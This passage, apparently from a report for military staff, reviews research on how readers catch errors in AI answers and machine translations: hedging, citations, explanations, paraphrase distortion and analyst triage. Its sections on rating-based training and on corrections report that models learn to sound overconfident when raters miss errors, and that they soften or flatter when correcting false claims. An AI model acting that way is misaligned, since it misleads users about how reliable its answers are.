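Hosking and colleagues found no such effect for complex language. The crowd's estimate of factual errors was about the same for simple answers (5.1%) as for complex ones (4.4%). If that holds for staff documents, technical vocabulary alone may hide fewer mistakes than a confident tone does.

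This result is especially relevant to checking because the workers, unlike most participants in the earlier experiments, could search the web and were asked to do so. The study does not report how often they searched. They may have skipped the search when an answer sounded confident, or searched and still missed the error.

### How ratings can reward a confident tone

Many developers train models on ratings like these, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People score or rank a model's answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their scores. Training then adjusts the language model to earn higher predicted scores, so it does not penalize errors that the raters miss.

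Suppose raters take one point off an answer for each error they notice, and notice errors at the highest rates consistent with the crowd's figures. A wrong answer would then lose an average of 0.57 points in a cautious tone and 0.09 in an assertive one. Training would favour the assertive version by nearly half a point, even if no rater preferred that tone for its own sake.

Raters may well prefer confident wording, too. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and its overall quality score, though good answers may have sounded more assertive. In a separate analysis, factual errors lowered the overall score much less than a refusal to answer did.

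Their evidence that training has made models more assertive is preliminary. Llama 2 13B, which its developer had trained with this method, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers scored equally well, but the models also differed in many other ways. Cohere's Command 52B earned similar quality scores with less assertive answers, so assertiveness and quality can be separated to some extent.

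*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024 Zhou and colleagues compared models at different stages of training and found that they came to prefer words of certainty after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reward models and the human preference data also penalised expressions of uncertainty. Park and colleagues examined explanations from six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found words of certainty in 23–36% of outputs and hedges in only 4–9%.

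### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether expressing doubt in an AI's answers encourages people to look for errors. In the experiment, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most of them also saw an answer, with links, from a fictional AI search engine. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot, and the researchers chose the questions so that half of the answers were wrong.

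One group saw the answers without hedges. In a second group, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and in a third, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group saw no AI answers. The researchers estimated the percentages using statistical models.

| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
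|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Reported doing their own web search | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |

First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", raised participants' accuracy by nearly nine points. Impersonal hedges, such as "it's not clear", raised it by four points, which could be chance. Participants' explanations of the hedges suggest why the wording might matter. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the doubt to the system's own limits, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. A first-person hedge gives readers a reason to doubt the tool, while an impersonal one suggests that nobody could do better. Participants' willingness to use the system again fell only after first-person hedges.

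Much overreliance remained even with hedging. When the AI was wrong, 64.7% of people who did not see its answer got the question right, compared with 33.0% of those who saw an answer with no hedge and 52.0% of those who saw an answer that opened with a first-person hedge. People who never saw the AI's answers performed best overall, though the AI was wrong half the time, so there was little reason to use it.

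The researchers placed hedges at random on right and wrong answers, so the hedges in this experiment carried no information about correctness. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when it was right. At those rates, a random hedge helps only if the AI is wrong more than about 26% of the time. Impersonal hedges raised accuracy by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 when it was right, which puts the threshold at about 43%. These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis, but they show why a model that is usually right could do more harm than good by hedging everything.

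Kim and colleagues also measured whether people checked the answers. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. The software logged clicks on the links in the AI's answers, and these did not increase. Before statistical adjustment, participants said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64–72% of questions, but they had clicked a link for only 31–35%. Some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source. Officers could similarly overstate their checking if headquarters asks whether they have checked the references.

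Hedging helped in the experiment by Kim and colleagues but did almost nothing in the one by Park and colleagues. This may be because Kim and colleagues compared hedged answers with a plain "Yes" or "No", whereas the neutral tone in the other experiment already contained words like "likely". Kim and colleagues also put their hedges at the start of the answer, where readers were unlikely to miss them. Scattering more hedges through a paragraph that already sounds uncertain may have little effect.

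### Doubt that disappears in rewriting

A hedge can warn readers only if it remains in the text they read. Belem and colleagues tested whether language models preserve a text's level of certainty when they paraphrase it. In one of their examples, a radiology report lists chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for what the scan shows. The model Qwen3 8B produced a paraphrase that presented the disease as the cause.

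They call such a change certainty distortion. If c stands for the certainty that a text expresses, the change is δ = c(rewrite) − c(original), and the distortion rate is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero. To estimate δ, they had another language model compare the two texts without knowing which was the original, and then repeat the comparison in the opposite order. They tested five models on single sentences:

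| Task | Share of rewrites with changed certainty |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 37.5–64.0% |
| Rewrite it as a newspaper report | 44.3–75.3% |
| Paraphrase a radiology finding | 24.3–38.3% |
| Simplify it for a patient | 12.5–26.8% |

Most of the models strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them, but Llama 3.3 weakened radiology findings more often than it strengthened them, and a small GPT model was roughly balanced on scientific text. Human-written news reports of the scientific findings also distorted claims, at a rate of 23.9% by the same measure, although their writers had other aims and more context.

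Some of these shifts are slight, and an individual reader might not notice many of them. When 129 people compared 240 of the pairs, they agreed only weakly about which text sounded more confident (Krippendorff's α of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement). The judging model matched the group's average opinion better than the typical individual did, so it is a reasonable measure of how confident a text sounds to readers in general.

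Repeated rewriting can make claims sound increasingly certain. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology findings, 20% of them sounded more certain than the original after one round and 40% did after five. The share of weakened claims did not grow in the same way. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round.

A staff's information goes through similar rounds, from a patrol's report to a summary, an annex and a briefing. If a model rewrites each document from the one before, "COBALT by 0400 ish??" may reach the briefing as "COBALT by 0400". Staff would eventually remove the hedge anyway, because orders are supposed to sound certain, but planners need to see it before then, while someone can still measure the route. The study did not test military text, and the fixed likelihood terms used in intelligence products may survive rewriting better than ordinary hedges do.

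Instructing models to paraphrase faithfully reduces distortion but does not eliminate it. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty. Distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases of scientific findings and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news reports. With the instruction about certainty, models weakened claims about as often as they strengthened them. That is better on average, but an opposite error elsewhere does not help an officer who reads one altered sentence.

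Larger models did not reliably produce less distortion. In the news task, distortion fell from 74.8% with the smallest Claude model to 55.7% with the largest, but it hardly changed across the GPT models. Rates were lower for whole documents, at 15–25% of the claims in academic abstracts and 2–5% of the sentences in radiology reports, though the researchers have validated that measure less thoroughly. In the abstracts, there were between 3 and 11 increases in certainty for every decrease.

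### Corrections that readers miss

Models hedge when they correct a user's mistake, although a flat statement would serve the reader better. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines how seven models respond when a request for study material or academic papers contains a false statement. Across five languages, the models objected in some way in 65.3% of their replies. Many objections were indirect, such as saying that a claim "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" when it was wrong. In 29.4% of all replies, the model both objected to the false statement and praised or confirmed it, usually with the approval first.

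The models also objected less often when the user attributed the false statement to a textbook than to a friend. If the same pattern holds for military sources, a planner who tells a model that the 0400 crossing time came from division may get a gentler correction than one who says it is a guess.

The researchers tested whether 300 speakers of English, German or Chinese noticed corrections in a model's replies. Participants rated the accuracy of five false statements, read a model's reply to each, and rated the statements again. The replies contained an explicit correction, an indirect correction, approval followed by an indirect correction, or approval alone. The researchers asked participants to judge the replies as study advice, so they were not looking for corrections.

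Among English and German speakers, only explicit corrections reliably lowered belief in the false statements. Even then, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate in just 46.7% of their final ratings, and German speakers in 43.8%. After indirect corrections, the figures were 28.7% and 28.6%. Among Chinese speakers, only approval followed by an indirect correction changed beliefs significantly. Politeness norms might explain this difference, but the Chinese speakers also had more education. The study also split participants across three languages and four kinds of reply, leaving only about 25 people in each group.

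The replies were real model output, not edited versions of one text, so they may have differed in more than directness. They were also long. In the models' replies overall, the correction took up two or three lines out of about 47, and a reader looking for search terms could easily miss it.

In *Pushback in a Haystack*, starting a model's reply with "Wait a minute" made the model object to false statements more often. In English, some models then objected as often as they did when asked directly whether the statement was true. The added words also led to some objections to true statements. The paper does not test whether readers understood these replies any better.

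Hedges weakened the models' corrections here, just as they reduced people's reliance on the AI's answers in the medical experiment. An instruction to hedge more would therefore help in some cases and hurt in others. When a model's crossing time is a guess, "I'm not sure, but 0400" gives the reader a reason to measure the route. But if the model has the distance and speed and has found the mistake, "0400 is wrong, because the drive takes 90 minutes" is more likely to get the order changed than a suggestion that the timings "may benefit from review".

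## Experiments on length, explanations, citations and layout in model output

Language models usually add reasons to their answers, often link to sources, and may use headings or bullets. These additions could help readers find mistakes by giving them more to compare with the facts, but they could also discourage checking, as a confident tone does.

### What readers can tell from an explanation

A model's internal probabilities carry some information about whether its answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that information readers can get from the text. They gave exam-style multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, and trivia questions to a version of GPT-4o. For multiple choice, they defined the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen letter, relative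 to the other three. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability of "true".

In the first set of experiments, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's own estimate. Steyvers and colleagues then compared the readers' estimates with the models' on two measures.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the typical distance between confidence and accuracy. The researchers sorted answers into bins by confidence and averaged the differences, giving larger bins more weight:

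ECE = Σ (nₘ ÷ N) × |average confidence in bin m − share right in bin m|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Suppose an officer gives 40 statements a 90% chance of being right, and 24 are right. The officer gives another 60 statements a 70% chance, and 30 are right. The error is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.24. The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' error and the model's.

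The other measure, AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means every right answer was given higher confidence than every wrong one. The discrimination gap is the difference between the model's AUC and the readers'.

| Model and questions | Model's AUC | Readers' AUC |
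|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers given the explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. If confidence follows normal distributions with equal spread, their scores correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of 0.3 to 0.4, compared with about 1 for the models.

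Readers' calibration error was also much larger than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the answers' accuracy. The choice of questions may explain part of that overconfidence. The researchers included many hard questions to get a wide range of model confidence, and the models got only 50–63% right, so anyone who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have guessed too high. The discrimination gap is the more robust finding, because AUC depends only on how people rank the answers.

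### Longer explanations

In a second set of experiments, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence.

People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but no better at telling whether it was correct. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version, and the data were about four times as likely if length had no effect on AUC as if it had one. In error-detection terms, length changed response bias but not sensitivity, as Chaiken's rule "argument length equals argument strength" predicts.

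The model-rewritten LinkedIn posts in the experiment by Joos and colleagues were 42% longer than the originals and seemed no more trustworthy. The results may differ because anyone can form a view of a LinkedIn post, whereas most participants in the question-answering experiment knew little about the subjects. When they overruled a model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Length may therefore matter most to readers who have no other basis for judging an answer.

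### Wording matched to the model's confidence

The same experiments varied how sure the explanation sounded, from "I am not sure" through "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure", and readers' confidence followed the wording. Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording depended on the model's own probability, p. Their rule used two cut-off points:

- "not sure" if p is at or below the lower cut-off
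- "somewhat sure" if p is between the cut-offs
- "sure" if p is above the upper cut-off

They kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to follow the rule, instead of building such a system. Both gaps were narrower for all three models in those ratings. These expressions of doubt were informative, unlike the randomly placed hedges in the medical experiment.

However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They could better tell which of the model's answers were doubtful, but they didn't know the right answers and couldn't look them up. An officer who learns that 0400 is a doubtful time for crossing Phase Line COBALT can measure the route, so matched wording might help more in a headquarters than it did here.

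### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, three source links, both, or neither.

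| Added to the answer | Accepted a right answer | Accepted a wrong answer | Confidence after a wrong answer (1–7) | Would ask a follow-up after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 | 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 | 47.1% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 | 25.6% |

When Theta gave only an answer, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. The useful comparisons are therefore down the columns. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, while sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

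An explanation also more than halved the share of people who wanted to ask Theta a follow-up question, even when the answer was wrong. With both additions, people accepted wrong answers about as often as with neither, but were 0.7 points more confident in the result.

Adding an explanation to an answer that already had sources raised accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. At those rates, an explanation improves overall accuracy only if the model is right more than 57% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the model has to be right more than 93% of the time for the explanation to help. These thresholds are rough estimates from raw averages.

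Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave the answer "yes" and then populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Readers needed no special knowledge to spot these contradictions, but they still accepted 69.7% of the self-contradictory wrong answers, compared with 83.3% of the consistent ones. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways too. Park and colleagues told their participants to look for errors, and those participants caught most contradictions.

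### Citations that don't support the answer

The links in Theta's answers were real and relevant, and mostly led to accurate information. Other experiments have attached worse ones.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. They saw no citations, one or five, and the citations were either search results for the answer or random links from other people's questions. Average trust on a ten-point scale was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, but the difference between one and five could be due to chance.

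After adjustment for demographics, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but the gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but they estimate that increase at only about 0.13 points, a third of the full gain. Their analysis also treats one person's ten ratings as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

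In the largest trial, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) showed 4,927 Americans answers to nine questions on public issues, taken from Google's AI search summaries. References raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale compared with the same text without them. For seven questions, the researchers also made versions in which one reference was broken or led to an irrelevant page. This changed trust by −0.02 points, within the margin of error of about 0.03.

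Readers therefore gave no sign of noticing the bad reference. They could hardly have noticed it without opening that link, so the result is stronger evidence of how rarely people open links than of how they react to a false one. The result fits the claim that citations raise trust even when they are invented, but the effect was small.

One of Google's answers, about how governments fight inflation, was more visibly flawed. It included measures against deflation and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Li and Aral found that references significantly increased trust in that answer too.

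These results are compatible with those for Theta because they measure different outcomes. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding links to an unexplained wrong answer also raised people's rating of how well Theta justified it, from 2.81 to 3.90 on a seven-point scale, yet fewer people accepted the answer. A citation can improve a reader's impression of a draft and still give the reader the means to reject it.

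### How often readers open the links

Theta's users opened at least one link in 26% of the answers that contained links. Kim and colleagues report that 189 of the 308 users never opened one, while 45 opened at least one every time.

Ding and colleagues recorded a check for 9.8% of answers with citations. They counted a check whenever someone moved the mouse over the citation number, which displayed the web address. The true rate was probably lower, because some of those movements may have been accidental and an address alone can't confirm a claim. Li and Aral counted every click on a page that also held the rating questions, so their totals don't measure how often people opened a reference.

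The figure is lower still in ordinary browsing. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the activity of 900 American adults. According to the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*, they clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% without. TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%* reports that 12,593 of 68,879 searches had a summary. The data are from March 2025, and habits may have changed since.

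The drop from 15% to 8% reflects both the effect of summaries and differences in the searches that produce them. When Li and Aral ran 11,372 queries through Google, summaries appeared for 49% of questions but 4% of searches for a particular website, and someone looking for a website is likely to click. The 1% figure doesn't have this problem, but it includes many searches whose answers nobody would bother to check.

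### When a citation prompts a check and when it replaces one

A citation makes a statement quicker to check, but it also suggests that someone has already checked it. Suppose citations cut the time for each check from six minutes to two, so that a reader with an hour can check 30 statements instead of 10. If the citations also make the reader feel sure enough to stop after five, they have halved the number of checks, from 10 to five. In Chaiken's model, the outcome depends on whether the reader still feels less sure than they want to be after seeing the citations.

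Readers may be more likely to check sources when an answer expresses doubt. In a pilot by Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, participants opened the source for 70% of answers that began "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others. The pilot had only six participants, so this evidence is weak. In the larger medical experiment, hedges increased reported web searches but not clicks on the links provided.

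When Li and Aral highlighted doubtful passages in answers without references, trust fell by 0.16 points and people spent five seconds less on the page. They had no link to follow, and apparently they moved on instead of checking.

A satisfying explanation may instead discourage checking. Theta's users opened links for 22% of wrong answers with an explanation and 28% of those without one, though across all answers the effect of explanations on clicking could be chance (p = 0.09). Circumstances seem to matter more. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and the rate of source clicking was 64%. The researchers had asked them not to search the web themselves, so the links were their only outside evidence. Being watched may also have made them more diligent.

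Readers who open a source often still miss the error. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. They also took about twice as long over the question. Because people chose whether to click, some of the difference may reflect other differences between the two groups.

A bad citation also doesn't necessarily put readers on guard. Ding and colleagues found no drop in trust in a chatbot's later answers after people inspected a random citation. A staff officer who finds one irrelevant endnote may likewise treat it as a slip and not check the others.

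### Headings, bullets and tables

Much of the research on explanations has tested plain paragraphs. ChatGPT's first answers to the questions for Theta ran from 48 to 213 words, some in bulleted or numbered lists. Kim and colleagues then told it to write each answer as one paragraph, so that layout couldn't affect the results.

The closest evidence on layout is about what people like or trust. Extra paragraphs did not make the LinkedIn posts seem more trustworthy, and Harris and Lin-Greenberg's newspaper page did not change readers' opinions.

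Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, showed 297 people AI text that appeared on the screen at different speeds and in different orders. Participants were most comfortable with text that appeared at 600 words a minute, slightly faster than most people read, and they rated its quality highest. Text that filled in backwards or in random order made the tool seem less trustworthy. Presentation can therefore change opinions of a text even when the wording stays the same, although findings about speed may not apply to headings or bullets.

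None of these studies counted missed errors. Preference ratings can't show how layout affects error detection, because a reader who prefers bullets to a paragraph may find more or fewer mistakes in them. A detection test would present the same statements as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table, with errors planted in some copies. For each layout, it would record how many errors readers caught, how many correct statements they wrongly flagged, and how many sources they opened.

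Layout could plausibly help or hurt. Here is the COBALT error in a movement table:

| Unit | Depart | Distance | Speed | Cross PL COBALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd Bn | 0300 | 30 km | 20 km/h | 0400 |

Dividing 30 by 20 shows that the last figure is wrong. A bullet reading "2nd Bn crosses PL COBALT at 0400" looks just as tidy but leaves out the distance and the speed. Participants in Park and colleagues' study caught missing steps far less often than contradictions. If the same is true here, a table helps because its distance and speed columns require the drafter to supply those figures, and a neat table without those columns would help no more than the bullet.

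### What people say about checking

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. One open question asked whether people check AI results, and if so, why and how. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said "always", and 24% said they check rarely or never.

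Some people said they check when the task is important, especially when a mistake could embarrass them at work. Others check because they have caught errors before. About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, but this habit offers little protection against a plausible, well-written error. Those who don't check said that the task was unimportant, that checking defeats the purpose of a time-saving tool, or that they had come to trust the results. One person checked at first but stopped after using AI for "an extended period of time". Such experience is a weak basis for trust, because people count the errors they never noticed as successes.

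Only 25% described comparing the output with other sources. Some of the rest may have done so without mentioning it, but others described reading the text through or looking at its grammar and tone.

Stated and measured checking compare as follows:

| Source | What the researchers counted | Share of people | Share of answers or visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley and colleagues | Say they check at least sometimes | 75% | – |
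| Kelley and colleagues | Describe using other sources | 25% | – |
| Ding and colleagues | Moved the mouse over a citation | 42% | 9.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | Opened a link | 39% | 26% |
| Pew Research Center | Clicked a link in an AI summary | – | 1% |

The survey and the click counts may be consistent. Someone who checks one answer in twenty can truthfully say "sometimes", and people may check by running a separate search, which a count of link clicks would miss. The claims of "always" are harder to reconcile with the click counts. If the 13% who said "always" used AI as much as everyone else, their checks alone would cover 13% of answers.

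A fairer test compares what the same people say and do. In the medical experiment, participants said they relied on their own reading of the linked sources for about twice as many questions as they clicked a link for. This suggests some overstatement in the survey too, but doesn't show how much.

Lack of awareness doesn't explain the shortfall, since 70% of survey respondents already believed that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents also marked phrases they liked or disliked in sample notices. "Verify the results" received four favourable marks for every unfavourable one, while "AI can make mistakes" received 1.5. Some respondents wanted to know how to verify anything. A specific instruction such as "Recalculate each crossing time from the route" would answer that question better than a general warning, but Kelley and colleagues measured only which notices people liked, not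 which ones they would follow.

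## Studies of fluent but wrong machine translation, including intelligence analysts

Readers of machine translation often can't check it against the original because they don't know the language, whereas most people in the citation experiments could have opened the source and chose not to. An English speaker given a Persian comment and its English translation can judge only how the English reads and whether it makes sense in context, which makes translation a useful test of fluency as a cue.

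Researchers can also score a translation's two main qualities, fluency and adequacy, separately. Fluency here means that the translation reads like good English, which a rater can judge without the original. Adequacy is how fully the translation keeps the original's meaning, which a rater can judge only by comparing it with the original or a trusted human translation.

Older translation programs often produced broken English. Neural systems produce much more fluent text, but Martindale, in *When Good MT Goes Bad*, found that early ones were consistently more likely than the statistical systems before them to produce fluent translations that failed to convey the original meaning. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, counted 434 such errors among 43,911 segments from a 2016 translation competition, or about 1%. Even rare errors of this kind can do harm. In October 2017,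 Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him without consulting an Arabic speaker.

### Trust after a garbled error and a fluent one

In the 2018 pilot, 89 Americans read five machine-translated news passages. After each one, they rated their trust in the system, saw a human translation of the passage, and rated the system again. Everyone read the same passages except the fourth, for which 29 people saw a good translation, 32 saw a garbled one that kept more of the meaning than its English suggested, and 28 saw a fluent one with the wrong meaning.

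The garbled passage lowered trust from 3.50 to 2.31, a drop of almost 0.9 standard deviations. After the fluent but wrong passage, trust fell by only 0.21 points, which was not reliably different from the change in the group with the good translation. Trust in the wrong passage itself rose slightly, from 3.00 to 3.11, after people saw the human version, though this could be chance.

A comprehension question confirmed that these readers had taken the wrong meaning from the machine translation. No question tested whether they noticed that the human translation contradicted it, so they may never have realised they had been misled. The garbled passage was hard to use as well as ugly, since about half of its readers misunderstood it. Martindale and Carpuat used only one example of each error, and trust recovered as soon as people saw another good translation.

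### What makes a wrong translation believable

Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021), in *Machine Translation Believability*, measured how far fluency explains which translations readers accept. Neural systems translated 1,976 segments of TED talks from Arabic, Persian and Korean into English. Sixty-three professional translators first scored each English segment for fluency and for believability, or how likely its meaning was to match the original. After that, they saw the original and scored adequacy.

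Fluency and believability were very strongly correlated (r = 0.94). Adequacy was less strongly correlated with believability (r = 0.73) and with fluency (r = 0.69). Raters also considered plausibility. For example, they did not believe "We need a human body. We should eat it", although it is fluent.

About 22% of the inadequate segments were believable. Combined with the other reported rates, this implies that a believable segment had about a 20% chance of being inadequate, compared with about 81% for an unbelievable one. Adequate segments were 3.7 times as likely to be believable as inadequate ones were, so believability was a stronger cue here than polish was in the invented staff's drafts before the model (2.7 times). But "adequate" meant above the rater's own average, so these figures measure how well believability ranked segments, not how often a user would meet an error.

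Fluency is a useful cue only while inaccurate translations tend to read badly. Griebel and Underwood's *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (2026) used software to score the fluency and faithfulness of 130,486 translated paragraphs from 106 novels. After controlling for paragraph length, it found that more fluent paragraphs by human translators and Google Translate were slightly less faithful. For TranslateGemma, a language model built for translation, the relationship was weaker and often indistinguishable from zero. The two studies used very different measures and texts, but together they suggest that once nearly all translations read well, the remaining differences in fluency are a poor guide to accuracy.

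### Analysts sorting comments they could not read

Intelligence agencies collect more foreign-language text than their linguists can read. Analysts who know the subject but not the language therefore scan machine translations, mark each document as relevant or "nothing to report", and send the relevant ones to a human translator. An error can waste the translator's time or leave an important document unread.

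Martindale and Carpuat (2025), in *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs*, tested 26 analysts from a US intelligence agency on this task. All had at least three months' experience of it and knew little or no Persian. They read machine translations of 61 Persian comments on news articles about the war in Ukraine or about Hezbollah and ISIS, shown in their original threads. For each comment, they judged whether it was relevant, which party it concerned and whether it was positive or negative, and said how confident they were. Two Persian-language analysts had supplied the correct answers from the originals. Most participants found the task at least as hard as their normal work.

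Twelve analysts saw one neural translation, from the multilingual system NLLB-200. The other 14 also saw a second one, from the commercial system SYSTRAN. For half of the tasks, all 26 also saw a translation from Motrans, a rule-based program that works from dictionaries. Its English is rough, with "who/when" where a Persian word could mean either, but each word in its output corresponds to something in the source.

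With one neural translation, analysts identified the party correctly almost 80% of the time and the sentiment 70.5% of the time. The Persian specialists had rated some translations as potentially misleading because they lost or distorted important information. Sentiment accuracy was 67.7% on those and 72.5% on the better ones, so analysts misjudged sentiment more than a quarter of the time even with the better translations. The gaps for the other two judgments were smaller, and with 12 analysts, the 4.8-point gap for sentiment could be chance. The misleading translations apparently did limited damage, perhaps because analysts could use the rest of the thread and their knowledge of the subject.

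### What a second translation added

The second neural translation multiplied the odds of a correct relevance judgment by 2.26 (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 3.74). Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an odds ratio of 2.26 doesn't mean being right 2.26 times as often. Martindale and Carpuat illustrate it with an analyst who starts at odds of 3 to 1:

| Translations shown | Odds of a correct judgment | Correct per 100 |
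|---|---|---|
| One neural | 3 : 1 | 75 |
| One neural and the rule-based one | 4.5 : 1 | 82 |
| Two neural | 6.8 : 1 | 87 |
| Two neural and the rule-based one | 5.3 : 1 | 84 |

A second neural translation would therefore cut this analyst's errors from 25 to 13 per 100. If the two gains had simply combined, all three translations would have brought the odds to about 10 to 1. They reached only 5.3 to 1, which is worse than two neural translations alone. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the difference between three translations and two neural ones could be chance, but the shortfall from 10 to 1 probably isn't. One possible reason is that a third version takes time to read and gives the analyst another disagreement to settle.

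The rule-based translation was more useful for spotting names. It multiplied the odds of a better score for identifying the party by 1.74, whereas it was unclear whether the second neural translation helped. Neither added translation reliably improved judgments of sentiment, which required the closest understanding of the text. Martindale and Carpuat recommend showing analysts two translations, but also support the existing practice of not reporting from a machine translation until someone who knows the language has verified it.

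The gain may be smaller in ordinary work. The researchers chose threads so that each of the four tasks had at least two comments where the first neural translation was potentially misleading and the second was usable. In an ordinary batch, both might fail on the same slang. In the larger set of 556 comments, the specialists rated 49% of NLLB-200's translations and 41% of SYSTRAN's as potentially misleading. If those failures were unrelated, both systems would mislead on about 20% of comments, but the true figure is probably higher because some comments are hard for both.

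A second translation checks the first because the second system works from the original Persian. A model that only rewrites the first translation in better English adds no evidence from the Persian, just as a second model that doesn't have the route can't check the crossing time at COBALT.

### Analysts whose confidence tracked their accuracy

These analysts tended to be more confident when they were right, which suggests that their confidence was not just an effect of fluent text. Higher confidence went with about 3.2 times the odds of a correct relevance judgment and 3.7 times the odds of a correct sentiment judgment. The second neural translation made analysts both more confident and more accurate.

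The analysts did better than the people Steyvers and colleagues studied, who could barely tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones when reading its explanations. The analysts did this kind of work professionally, and deciding whether a comment concerns Hezbollah is easier than answering an exam question in an unfamiliar subject. They were also wary, and fewer than half felt safe relying on any single system in the study, while 65% felt safe relying on the two neural systems together and 73% on a neural system with Motrans.

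Martindale and Carpuat found that analysts were more often right when they felt surer. They call the analysts' confidence well calibrated, but they did not show that analysts who felt 80% sure were right 80% of the time. Their analysis also pools good and misleading translations, so it can't show whether confidence was still a useful guide on the misleading ones.

The experiment did not isolate the effect of fluency. Motrans reads more roughly than the neural systems, but it also makes different mistakes, and analysts always saw it beside a neural translation. A test of fluency would need translations with the same errors in both smooth and awkward English. The experiment also included no large language models, because none was available when the researchers had the comments translated. These models can also produce fluent mistranslations. Experts assessed three commercial models on the Greek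 of the ancient physician Galen in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), which warns that fluent output can hide serious mistakes from anyone who can't read the source.

### Lulled, or unable to check

Some readers who accept a wrong translation may feel sure of it and see no need to check, while others may have doubts but no way to resolve them. A warning could help the first group but would only make the second more uneasy.

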